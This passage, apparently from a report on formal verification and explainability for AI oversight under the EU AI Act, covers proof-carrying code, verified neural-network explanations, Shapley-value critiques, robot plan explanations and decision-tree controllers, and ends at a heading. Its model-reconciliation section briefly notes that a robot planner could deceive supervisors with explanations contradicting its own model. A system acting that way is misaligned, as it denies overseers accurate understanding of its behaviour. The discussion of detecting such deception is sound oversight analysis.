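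If the designer repairs the arbiter, the certificate could be a list of a million states that includes the starting state. A small program checks that no step leads out of the list and that no state on it misses a deadline. This proves that the arbiter always answers in time, but an engineer who read all million entries might still not know how. She would learn more from the sentence "The arbiter serves three components in turn, one per cycle".

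Some certificates do explain why a result holds. The subtraction that proved a better test mark never lowers the logistics company's score also showed the reason. But a checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so it would also accept a table of all 45,450 possible inputs and their scores.

### Programs that come with a proof

The same distinction applies to software written by language models. A model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, in a language such as Dafny or Lean. A checker then rejects the proof if it contains a mistaken or invented step, and the model can try again. So people do not have to trust the model, or even read the proof, to know that the program meets the specification.

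They do have to read the specification. Suppose the logistics company asks a language model for a new scoring program and gives it only the auditor's requirement that an applicant who would pass without a gap must not fail because of one. A program that gives every applicant 0 points meets this requirement. Nobody would pass even without a gap, so the proof is one line long and correct. A program that gives everyone 100 points also meets the requirement.

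Hardware engineers call the first case a *vacuous* pass. They check for it by replacing part of the specification and seeing whether the result changes. Chockler quotes researchers at IBM who found that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first ran them on a new design. The researchers said that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's surroundings. These specifications were written by professional engineers for circuits, where what counts as correct is clearer than in hiring.

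Another check, called *coverage*, changes the system instead. If the proof still succeeds after someone deletes the rule about certificates, the specification does not depend on that rule. Simple versions of this check can mislead. In Chockler's example, a single request receives three grants, and the specification requires only that every request eventually gets one. Removing any one grant does not violate the specification, so by this check none of them matters. But once two are removed as a contingency, removing the third does violate it, so each grant has a responsibility of 1/3.

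The company can also add requirements. For example, it could require that an applicant with eight years of experience, the certificate, full marks and no gap go through. This rules out the program that gives everyone 0 points, but not one that accepts only people with full marks. Each requirement excludes some bad programs, but no checker can determine whether the company has included every requirement it needs. Having the language model write the specification too does not help, because the checker would then confirm only that the model's program meets the model's specification, which may differ from what the company wants.

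As language models take over more of the programming and proving, people have to spend more of their effort judging specifications. This is usually less work than reading the program, but it requires knowing the job the program is supposed to do. In hiring, a recruiter or a works council might notice a missing requirement sooner than a programmer would. A rejected applicant would not learn why she scored 57 even from a good specification with a correct proof.

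### What an investigator could use

Under the AI Act, these methods are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the logistics company specifies that no rejection letter goes out before a recruiter has confirmed the rejection, and an applicant receives a letter without that confirmation. If the logs required by Article 12 record both letters and confirmations, an investigator can use the logs as a trace. A tool like the one in RuleBase would mark the sending of this letter and the missing confirmation, and leave thousands of other entries unmarked. The tool needs a formal specification but no model of the software, so it also works if the score came from a neural network. If the company logged only the letters, the investigator could not detect the violation.

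To divide responsibility among the scoring program, the mail program and the recruiter, the investigator needs a formal model of everything each of them could have done. Few companies are likely to have one, and Articles 12 to 14 do not require it. If the provider supplies the model, the investigator should check how much the result depends on it, since a provider could shift responsibility to the recruiter by changing how the model represents her choices. A neural network would probably appear in the model as a component that can return any score. The analysis could then show that its score mattered, but not how the network arrived at it.

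The investigator may also ask what the recruiter knew. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the responsibility that someone should expect to have, given what they know. In the standard example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. A recruiter who had no reason to think that letters could go out without her confirmation would likewise have little blame, even if she could have stopped this one. Chockler points out that the law does not define causes, responsibility or blame this way. She recommends the method as a guide for legal inquiries, so a court would still have to decide who is liable.

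## A tumour classifier with nine inputs and explanations that are proved

Finding out how a neural network arrived at its output requires analysing the network itself. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier to work out which inputs a network's prediction depends on. One of its examples is a small network trained on breast cancer data from Wisconsin, which classifies a tumour as benign or malignant from nine scores that describe its cells, such as how uniform they are in size. A pathologist overseeing this classifier might want to know which scores to recheck before relying on the result.

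### Inputs that settle a prediction

An *abductive explanation* is a set of inputs, all of them needed, whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. The rejected job applicant's experience, test mark and gap form such a set.

A *robust explanation* makes a weaker promise, because it lets each of the other inputs vary only by up to a chosen amount ε. With x for the tumour's scores and E for the inputs in the explanation, the condition is:

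if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in E, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i, then class(x′) = class(x).

The set of all nine inputs always meets this condition, because nothing is left to vary. Researchers therefore look for an *optimal* robust explanation, which loses its guarantee if any input is removed. To show that an explanation is optimal, they need a counterexample for each input in it.

### Nine queries

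De Palma and colleagues set ε to 0.6 and go through the inputs in order. In each query, the next input varies together with those that have already turned out to be harmless, and the verifier checks whether the prediction can change. The table compares the standard method with their new one:

| Query | Standard method varies | Answer | New method varies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1, then 1–2, up to 1–5 | holds each time | the same | holds each time |
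| 6 | 1–5 and 6 | fails | 1–5 and 6 | fails |
| 7 | 1–5 and 7 | undecided | 1–5 and 7 | undecided |
| 8 | 1–5 and 8 | holds | 1–5, 7 and 8 | fails |
| 9 | 1–5, 8 and 9 | undecided | 1–5, 7 and 9 | fails |

The standard method returns inputs 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation. The verifier found a counterexample only for input 6. It ran out of time on inputs 7 and 9, so the method kept them even though they may not be needed.

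The new method produces a *verifier-optimal* explanation. It marks input 7 as unknown and lets it keep varying in later queries. This gives the verifier a larger range of cases to search, and it finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9. In the final explanation, inputs 1 to 5 are harmless, 6, 8 and 9 are "counterfactuals", and 7 is unknown. The pathologist learns that the first five scores could all be wrong by as much as 0.6 without changing the classification, so she should recheck the other four.

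De Palma and colleagues consider the counterfactuals more important than the unknown input, but this is doubtful for input 8. The standard method proved that input 8 can vary along with the first five as long as input 7 keeps its value. Every counterexample for input 8 therefore also changes input 7. If the new method had tested input 8 first, it would have classed 8 as harmless, and 7 could have become the counterfactual.

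### How the verifier reaches an answer

A network of this kind consists of layers of *activation units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The network predicts the class with the highest output, and the verifier tries to prove that the margin between this output and every other one stays positive.

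Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which may vary between −1 and 1, and this margin:

margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The verifier first bounds each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. These bounds are too loose to settle the question.

The verifier then *branches* on a unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit is off and the first is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the same calculation applies to the second. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier returns "holds".

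Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1, which proves that the margin is at least 0.5. De Palma and colleagues' verifier uses linear bounds of this kind. It also tries specific inputs, and returns "fails" as soon as one of them changes the class.

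Each branching splits one problem into two. If the bounds stay too loose until the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, a network with n units produces 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and far too many to check for 100. Verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, the verifier has a time limit and returns "undecided" if time runs out.

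### From 20 units to 230,000

An image has hundreds of inputs, and the standard method can need a query for each. De Palma and colleagues' program, FAVEX, saves time by first testing large groups of pixels together and halving a group when the proof fails. It can also reuse the branches from the previous query, and it starts its search for a counterexample from the last near miss. On a 20-unit network that recognises traffic signs, FAVEX took 26 seconds on average, compared with 345 seconds for an earlier method.

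The following results are for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The first two rows show standard explanations and the last two show verifier-optimal ones. The unit counts for the two larger networks refer to slightly larger colour images.

| Activation units | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
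| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

On the largest network, the standard method took almost four hours per image and found no counterexamples. Its explanations averaged 452 pixels, all included because the verifier ran out of time. The new method's explanations averaged 457 pixels, and it found counterexamples for 207 of them. For small colour photographs, where the network has about 17 million parameters, the new method took 109 minutes. The figures for the largest network are averages over only three images.

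De Palma and colleagues put the time needed at around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters. They add that such networks are small compared with many in real use, and these ones had been trained to be easy to verify. Language models are much larger, and verifiers can at best handle some of their components.

### Clearing many inputs at once

Changing two inputs together can change the prediction even if changing either one alone would not, so a program cannot test each pixel separately and leave every one that passes out of the explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out many pixels at once by adding up how much each could reduce the predicted class's margin over each rival class. Its program derives these amounts from linear bounds computed for the whole network.

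In an example from the paper, the margin can shrink by 10 for one rival class and by 20 for another. Input A could reduce the two margins by 2 and 8, input B by 7 and 4, and input C by 3 and 3. The program first removes C from the explanation, which uses up at most 30 per cent of either margin, and then A, which uses up at most 40 per cent. Together they could reduce the margins by up to 5 and 11. Removing B as well would raise the first total to 12, above the limit of 10, so B stays in the explanation. The program then computes tighter bounds for the remaining inputs and tries again.

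For one traffic sign network, FAME found explanations with 322 inputs in 7 seconds, while VERIX+, an earlier method with an exact verifier, took 185 seconds to find explanations with 338. For another traffic sign network, FAME's explanations were larger than VERIX+'s, with 333 inputs compared to 313, although the paper claims that they are consistently smaller.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a deeper network for small colour photographs, where the exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image and cleared an average of 476 out of 1,024 pixels. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full procedure, even though the last stage should only be able to increase the number cleared. Either way, more than half of the image remains in the explanation. FAME's bounds alone cannot distinguish the pixels that matter from those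 the bounds were too loose to clear, whereas FAVEX has a counterexample for some of the pixels in its explanations.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder to find

The explanation also depends on the order in which the program tries the inputs. For a traffic sign network with 100 units, FAVEX's explanations averaged 852 pixels with one order and 287 with another. Both kinds of explanation come with a proof, so a provider can choose between them, as it can among several valid counterfactuals.

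Trying every order would take far too long, and finding the smallest explanation is harder than verification. Even with a verifier that answered every query instantly, a program might need exponentially many queries to find it. But for networks that add up a separate contribution from each input, as the logistics company's formula does, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

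*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage disappears once each contribution can depend on a small, fixed number of inputs together. A stricter condition recovers some of the advantage. When two contributions share an input, the condition uses the worst value of that input for each contribution separately, even if the two values contradict each other. An explanation that meets this condition is still valid, but it may be larger than necessary.

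A weaker guarantee requires only that the prediction stays the same with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that researchers turned to this version because strict explanations can be too large to be informative. For a decision tree, however, a program can quickly find a strict explanation without superfluous inputs, while the same task is NP-hard for the probabilistic version, because fixing one more input can lower the probability.

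Bassan and colleagues find that the problem becomes manageable again for *global* explanations, which have to reach the required probability only on average over all cases. Such explanations would suit an auditor better than a patient, because the probability for an individual patient can be much lower than an average of 95 per cent.

### When Shapley values put an irrelevant input first

Because such proofs are slow, many people use heuristic methods such as SHAP, which estimates each input's Shapley value. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. Their classifier has four yes-or-no inputs. Suppose it orders a second test on a tumour if exactly one of three warning signs is present and the patient has not already had that test.

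The classifier does not order a second test for one patient, who has none of the three warning signs and has not already had the test. The absence of all three signs is enough to guarantee this result. It is also the only abductive explanation, so her test history is irrelevant.

As with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the calculation uses every possible order, here the order in which a doctor learns the patient's four inputs. At each step, the doctor works out what share of all patients who match the known inputs would get the test, with every combination of the unknown ones equally likely. The Shapley value of the test history is the average change in this share when the doctor learns it:

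| Doctor learns the test history | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 11/64, or about 0.17. Each of the three warning signs has a value of about −0.12. A chart that sorts the inputs by the size of their values would therefore put the irrelevant input at the top.

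Defenders of Shapley values reply that the two approaches may measure different kinds of importance, according to critics in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). The critics answer that, for some classifiers, an input crucial to the prediction gets a Shapley value of zero. They cannot see how such a value would not mislead decision-makers.

The defenders have a point, because the test history does matter for patients with exactly one warning sign, and the calculation includes them. A Shapley value correctly measures how much a piece of information shifts the expected result on average. But the pathologist wants to know what settled the result for this patient, and if she followed the chart she would check the wrong entry. She could see from the plus sign that the test history pointed towards a second test, but only if she knows how to read it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this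 defence because the test history plays no part in producing or changing this patient's result.

They also checked all 65,534 classifiers that have four yes-or-no inputs and do not always give the same answer. In 62 per cent of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one case. But each classifier has 16 cases, and the problem occurred in only about a tenth of all cases. An irrelevant input ranked above all others, as in the example, in about one case in 600. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such errors can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs, but does not establish how common they are. The counts also do not show how often the errors occur in classifiers that people train and use.

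### Choosing ε

The proof for the tumour covers changes of up to ε = 0.6. If ε were 0, nothing could vary and an explanation with no inputs would be valid. Any set that works for a large ε also works for a smaller one, so a provider who wants short explanations can choose a small ε. The pathologist could reasonably ask for an ε based on how much two experts typically differ when scoring the same sample. The proof would then show which disagreements cannot affect the result.

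A value of 0.6 seems too large for that. The scores in the example run from 0.2 to 1. If they are the database's scores of 1 to 10 divided by ten, the definition would let a score of 7 rise to 13, above the maximum of 10. The definition also lets every input vary independently, so the counterexample that keeps a score in the explanation may be a combination of scores that no real tumour has.

For the handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 lets a pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, so the proof covers a slightly faded stroke but not a missing one. Erasing a pixel outside the explanation could still change the classification.

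Some changes of class are also more dangerous than others. It is worse for a car to mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign than for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets the user name the dangerous class. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the prediction towards that class. It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε without the dangerous class overtaking the correct one. The basic guarantee covers only the named class, so the prediction could still change to a third class, and the user has to know in advance which mistake is dangerous.

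### Pixels and reasons

A pathologist can read a list of four scores and look at the sample again. Article 14 requires that she be able to interpret the output, and a list of 457 pixels would hardly help her do that. De Palma and colleagues show one digit whose counterfactual pixels suggest how it could turn into another, but the viewer has to recognise the shape. The proof covers only individual pixels, not strokes or loops.

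These methods therefore seem better suited to systems with a few meaningful inputs, such as SCHUFA's new score, which uses twelve criteria. Explaining such a system takes fewer queries, and its inputs already have names that people understand.

Even then, the explanation lists inputs but doesn't show whether a score was too high or too low. The counterexamples can show this, so a provider should supply them too. The proof is also only about the network, not the disease. If the network had learned to rely on which hospital sent the sample, a verifier could correctly prove that the hospital determines the prediction, and the pathologist would have to notice that this is a bad reason.

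### Proofs that a second program can check

Everything so far assumes that the verifier works correctly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving this for a neural network verifier as close to infeasible, so an auditor needs certificates here too.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate for a "holds" result as a tree that records how the verifier branched, with a list of numbers at the end of each branch. Using these numbers to combine the inequalities for that branch produces a contradiction.

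In the tiny network above, the first branch covers x from 0 to 1, where the margin is 1.5 − x. A counterexample would need a margin of zero or less, so x would have to be at least 1.5, but x is at most 1 in this branch. Adding these two inequalities, each multiplied by 1, gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The list for this branch is (1, 1), and the checker only has to multiply and add to verify it. The checker must also confirm that the branches together cover every case.

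The checker can also be faulty. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou, a widely used verifier that produces such proofs, has a built-in checker that uses floating-point arithmetic. This arithmetic rounds numbers, so a small enough error could make a false proof look valid. Researchers have also built a checker that is itself proved correct.

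The proofs can become very long, because their size depends on how often the verifier branches, which can grow exponentially with the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). But an auditor does not need a proof for every query. For the tumour classifier, the auditor would need only one proof that inputs 1 to 5 can vary together and three counterexamples to run through the network. Input 7 would need no evidence, because the explanation includes no claim about it.

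For larger networks, a provider currently has to choose between speed and proofs of this kind. Boumazouza and colleagues report that Marabou does not scale to large networks and cannot use graphics processors, which FAVEX relies on for its speed. An auditor who receives a FAVEX explanation for a network with 230,000 units can check the counterexamples, but has to trust the verifier about the pixels it marked as harmless.

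## A robot whose supervisor expects a different plan

Unlike a pathologist, who interprets one classification at a time, a robot's supervisor watches a series of actions, some of which make sense only in light of later ones. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives because it could otherwise topple over. A supervisor who does not know this sees the robot fold up its arm for no apparent reason.

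### Two models of the same robot

Suppose Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Its *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, works from a model of the task. The model contains the starting state, the goal, and the cost, conditions and effects of each action. A plan is *optimal* in a model if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower total cost in that model. If every action costs 1, Fetch's optimal plan is to pick up, tuck, drive and put down, for a total cost of 4.

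The supervisor has a model too, which consists of her beliefs about what the robot can and must do. It lacks three facts:

- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The supervisor therefore expects Fetch to take three actions: pick up the block, drive, and put the block down. Fetch's plan is right according to its own model, but according to hers it includes an unnecessary action.

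There are two remedies. The robot can follow an *explicable plan*, which stays close to what the supervisor expects even if the robot has a cheaper one. Or it can keep its plan and give her the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in her model, which is called *model reconciliation*. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. With M_R for the robot's model, M_S for the supervisor's, π* for the robot's optimal plan and E for the corrections, the conditions are:

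explicable plan: π works in M_R, and C(π, M_S) ≈ C*(M_S)

model reconciliation: C(π*, M_S + E) = C*(M_S + E), with E as small as possible

Here the robot has to explain something, because every plan that works includes tucking and so costs at least 4 in her model.

Her colleague has read in the manual that Fetch must tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving, but he does not know that tucking does both. He expects a separate action, crouching, which only lowers the torso. His expected plan therefore has five actions: pick up, tuck, crouch, drive and put down. Both remedies work for him, since Fetch can either perform the unnecessary crouch, which adds one action to its plan, or tell him that tucking also lowers the torso.

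### Choosing between a detour and an explanation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh the two remedies against each other. It looks for the plan and corrections with the lowest value of:

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R))

|E| is the number of corrections, and α sets how much the robot's extra costs count. For the colleague, the extra crouch scores α and the explanation scores 1, so Fetch crouches if α is below 1 and explains if it is above 1. The balance shifts if Fetch makes ten trips. Crouching every time then scores 10α, while one correction is enough for all ten if he remembers it, so explaining is better as soon as α exceeds 0.1.

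The researchers demonstrate this with a robot that searches a damaged building while its supervisor monitors it using an outdated map. Rubble blocks the route she expects. With a low α, the robot clears another corridor, which takes considerable effort, and tells her only that one passage is blocked. With a higher α, it takes an easier route through newly opened passages but has to tell her about three changes to the map. As with Fetch, even the plan closest to her expectations requires the robot to correct her map.

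### Searching for the smallest correction

To find the smallest explanation, a program starts from the supervisor's model and applies corrections to it, trying smaller sets before larger ones. After each change it computes the best plan in the corrected model and checks whether the robot's plan is equally cheap. For Fetch's first supervisor, the search looks like this:

| Correction | Plan she would then expect | Fetch's plan in her model |
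|---|---|---|
| None | pick up, drive, put down | costs 1 too much |
| Tucking lowers the torso | pick up, drive, put down | costs 1 too much |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | pick up, crouch, drive, put down | does not work, because the torso stays up |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, drive, put down | optimal |

One of the three facts is enough for the explanation. The program tries only corrections that agree with the robot's model, so the explanation is faithful to the model, although it is incomplete.

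The search becomes slow because each corrected model is a new planning problem, and ten differences allow 1,024 combinations. The program saves some time by first trying corrections involving actions in the robot's plan or the expected plan. Chakraborti and colleagues tested it on standard planning problems after randomly deleting facts from the supervisor's model. For stacking blocks, two or three corrections out of ten were enough, but for a parcel delivery problem the explanations contained four or all five of the missing facts. On one block problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

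A minimal explanation can also become invalid. If the first supervisor later reads the manual and learns that driving requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouch, as her colleague does. A *monotonic* explanation stays valid whatever else she learns about the robot's model. The smallest one for Fetch has two corrections: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it.

This longer explanation omits that the arm must be tucked. Fetch's plan is now optimal in her model, but so is a plan in which it crouches instead of tucking its arm. If she takes over and drives it crouched with its arm stretched out, it could topple. An explanation can therefore justify the robot's plan without teaching her enough to steer the robot herself.

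### What people did with the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues later tested the idea with the search robot in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). In the first study, 22 students played the robot. They saw the true map and a plan, and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Most of the 12 students who received only this instruction marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of these students' explanations matched the minimal ones that the program looks for.

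In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor. They saw 12 maps with plans and judged whether each plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. Participants who asked for explanations mostly gave the right answer.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the right answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so participants could do well by simply believing the robot. Incomplete explanations were a better test. On some maps they showed that the plan worked but not that it was optimal, and participants mostly noticed the difference. But none of the plans would have failed, so the study does not show whether explanations help a supervisor catch a bad plan.

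The game also produced figures for the trade-off. The last column is calculated from the averages in the other two, which come from different maps, so it is only a rough guide:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | above 0.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | between 0.13 and 0.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | below 0.13 |

Avoiding explanations nearly tripled the cost of the robot's plan. Even then, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, although the plan was already optimal on their own map. The definitions assume that the supervisor can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, but people cannot do this reliably. Participants fell roughly into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily than the other, so no single α would suit everyone.

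### Guessing what the supervisor believes

The researchers knew their participants' model exactly because they had drawn the map, but a robot at work has to guess its supervisor's model. If Fetch mistakes the first supervisor for her colleague, it will tuck and then crouch. She expected neither, so in trying to look sensible the robot adds a second pointless action.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's mental model, since nobody wants to spell out everything they believe. In its system, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's own data to predict how the user's mental model differs from the robot's model. The user doesn't have to describe her beliefs, but if the prediction is wrong, the robot corrects a mistake she never made and leaves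 the real one uncorrected.

The robot can also look for one explanation that works for several possible supervisors. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls such an explanation *conformant*. Fetch could tell both supervisors that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. The colleague already knows the first fact, and the other supervisor does not need the second. Covering more people makes the explanation longer. There may also be several minimal explanations, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

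The robot can avoid some of the guessing by letting the supervisor ask questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why not drive without tucking?" into an extra constraint, and the planner looks for a plan that satisfies it. Fetch's planner would find none, which answers her question whatever else she believes. But she can only ask about something she has noticed, and the colleague who sees Fetch tuck and crouch as he expected has no reason to ask anything.

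### When expected behaviour hides the reason

A good argument for explicable behaviour is that it makes faults easier to spot. If a robot rarely does something unexpected for good reasons, an unexpected movement is more likely to mean a fault, and its supervisor can stop it sooner. This helps with the duty in Article 14 to detect anomalies, though that duty will apply to many robots only through the rules for machinery.

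But Fetch's extra crouch also confirms the colleague's false belief that tucking leaves the torso up. He might later tuck the arm by remote control while something lies under the torso, and the torso would come down on it. Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. The colleague's interpretation fitted every movement he saw but was wrong, so for this purpose the explicable plan is worse than the odd-looking one, which would at least have made him ask why.

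Model reconciliation avoids this only because the researchers chose to require true corrections, meaning ones that agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict the model. To detect such deception, an overseer or auditor would have to compare the explanation with the robot's model.

### Turning a table into a tree

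Comparing models requires the system to have a model made of facts that people can state. Many control systems instead use a *controller*, also called a policy, which assigns an action to every state the system can be in. Programs can synthesise a controller from a specification and prove that the controller meets it, or learn one by trial and error. Synthesised controllers are usually tables, and one for a car's cruise control has about 300,000 lines.

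The tool dtControl, which Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, introduced, turns such a table into a *decision tree*. Each inner node of the tree contains a yes-or-no question about the state, and each leaf contains an action. The tool works as follows:

1. If all rows have the same action, it makes a leaf with that action.
2. Otherwise it tries out many questions, such as whether a room is at most 20.6 degrees, and divides the rows by the answer.
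3. It keeps the question that leaves the two groups most uniform.
4. It treats each group as a new table and starts again.

The tool measures uniformity by *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of rows with a particular action. Suppose a table has four rows with "on" and four with "off". A question that separates them perfectly gives two groups with an entropy of 0 each. A question that leaves three rows of one kind and one of the other in each group gives two groups with an entropy of 0.81 each, so the tool chooses the first question.

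A tree built this way represents the table exactly, but it can still be huge. It often becomes much smaller if the controller is *permissive*, meaning it allows several actions in some states. The tool can then keep an action that many states share and drop the others. A permissive controller for two heaters in a ten-room building covered 26,244 states, and its tree shrank to three questions and four leaves. One heater runs when the second room is at most 20.625 degrees, and the other when the fifth room is. The researchers could therefore see that the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten.

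The table below gives the number of nodes, counting both questions and leaves. The last column comes from a later version of the tool, described in *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021).

| Controller | States | Tree with all permitted actions | Tree with some actions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 271 | 253 | 7 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 |
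| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 3 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 31,499 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 97 |

The truck's tree is still far too large to read. So is the tree for an aircraft controller that allowed only one action per state from the start. That tree needs over 900,000 nodes.

### What a smaller tree loses

The three-node tree for the cruise control slows the car until it reaches its minimum speed. The car never hits the one in front, but it falls further and further behind. Dropping actions sacrificed the controller's other aim, which was to keep the distance short. When the researchers let the tree use questions based on the equations of motion, 11 nodes were enough to keep every permitted action. The compact trees also helped the researchers find a mistake in the traffic model, because they could see the car braking when the one in front was far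 away.

Dropping actions can break a guarantee. If a robot may safely either wait or drive in some state, a tree that keeps only "wait" will never get the robot to its destination.

Newer tools also change the controller's behaviour, within limits. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) search for the best controller among all trees up to a chosen depth. In one model with 1.5 million states, they cut a tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1 per cent of the performance. In a small maze, where each move has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the best controller takes 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree four questions deep. A tree two questions deep takes 13.3 steps.

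The simpler maze tree, however, produces stranger behaviour. In one cell, it keeps sending the robot into a wall until the robot happens to slip into the cell above. A supervisor could memorise the tree and still think the robot was broken. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the related point that a strategy and its written form can differ in complexity.

The most recent version of dtControl lets the user set the permitted loss, ε. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, measure it from the system's starting state s₀, where V is the value of a controller, such as its probability of reaching the goal:

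|V(tree, s₀) − V(best controller, s₀)| ≤ ε

The tool first removes states that the system never reaches or in which the choice of action hardly matters. After building a tree, it tries replacing questions near the bottom with a single action. A model checker computes the value of each candidate tree, and the tool rejects any that lose more than ε. Trees distilled from learned controllers often have no such limit.

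In one example, a robot must reach a repair site on a hillside while avoiding obstacles, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south. The older version of the tool needed 33 nodes to represent the best controller. Removing irrelevant states reduced this to 21 without loss, and an ε of 0.001 reduced it to five. With the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down. It may slide into an obstacle on the way up, a risk that the best controller reduces by moving right sooner.

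With an ε of 0.01, nearly half of the 38 test systems needed a tree with only one node, so one action is good enough everywhere. Such a tree is less informative than it looks, because the controller picks a random action wherever the named one is unavailable. The limit can also be too loose. If even the best controller reaches the goal only 0.8 per cent of the time, a tree that never reaches it is still within an ε of 0.01.

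### Reading the tree as an overseer

If the system runs on the tree, the tree accurately shows which action the system takes, however much performance the engineers gave up. If the system still runs on the original table and the overseer receives a simplified tree, she will misread the system wherever the two differ. She needs to be told whether the system runs on the tree or the table.

Even a faithful tree leaves out the reasons for the robot's actions. For Fetch, it could include the rule "if the arm is not tucked, tuck it" without mentioning that the robot might otherwise topple. The overseer could predict the robot's next action but not judge whether she can safely skip it. Model reconciliation would help her make that judgment. Kinská and colleagues compare tools by tree size and running time, not by whether people understand the trees, and they acknowledge that complicated questions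 can make even a small tree hard to follow.

The limit ε applies only to runs from the starting state, which causes a further problem when the overseer intervenes. A tree with an ε of 0.001 may choose an action that always fails in a state that one run in a thousand reaches. The hillside robot's best controller never enters the leftmost column of the map, so the tool ignores that column. If the overseer stops the robot and someone sets it down there, the tree will still give it an action, but the guarantee won't cover what happens next. The provider could have the model checker repeat the calculation from every place where people are likely to restart the robot, and tell the overseer which places passed.

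## A small transformer and the length of a proof about it

The behaviour of a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, depends on matrices of learned numbers. It has no table of actions that a program could turn into a tree, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from these matrices which algorithm the network has learned. They usually support their account with experiments on sample inputs, which can miss cases where the account fails. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the account to prove how accurate the network is, and see how short they can make the proof.

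### Finding the largest of four numbers

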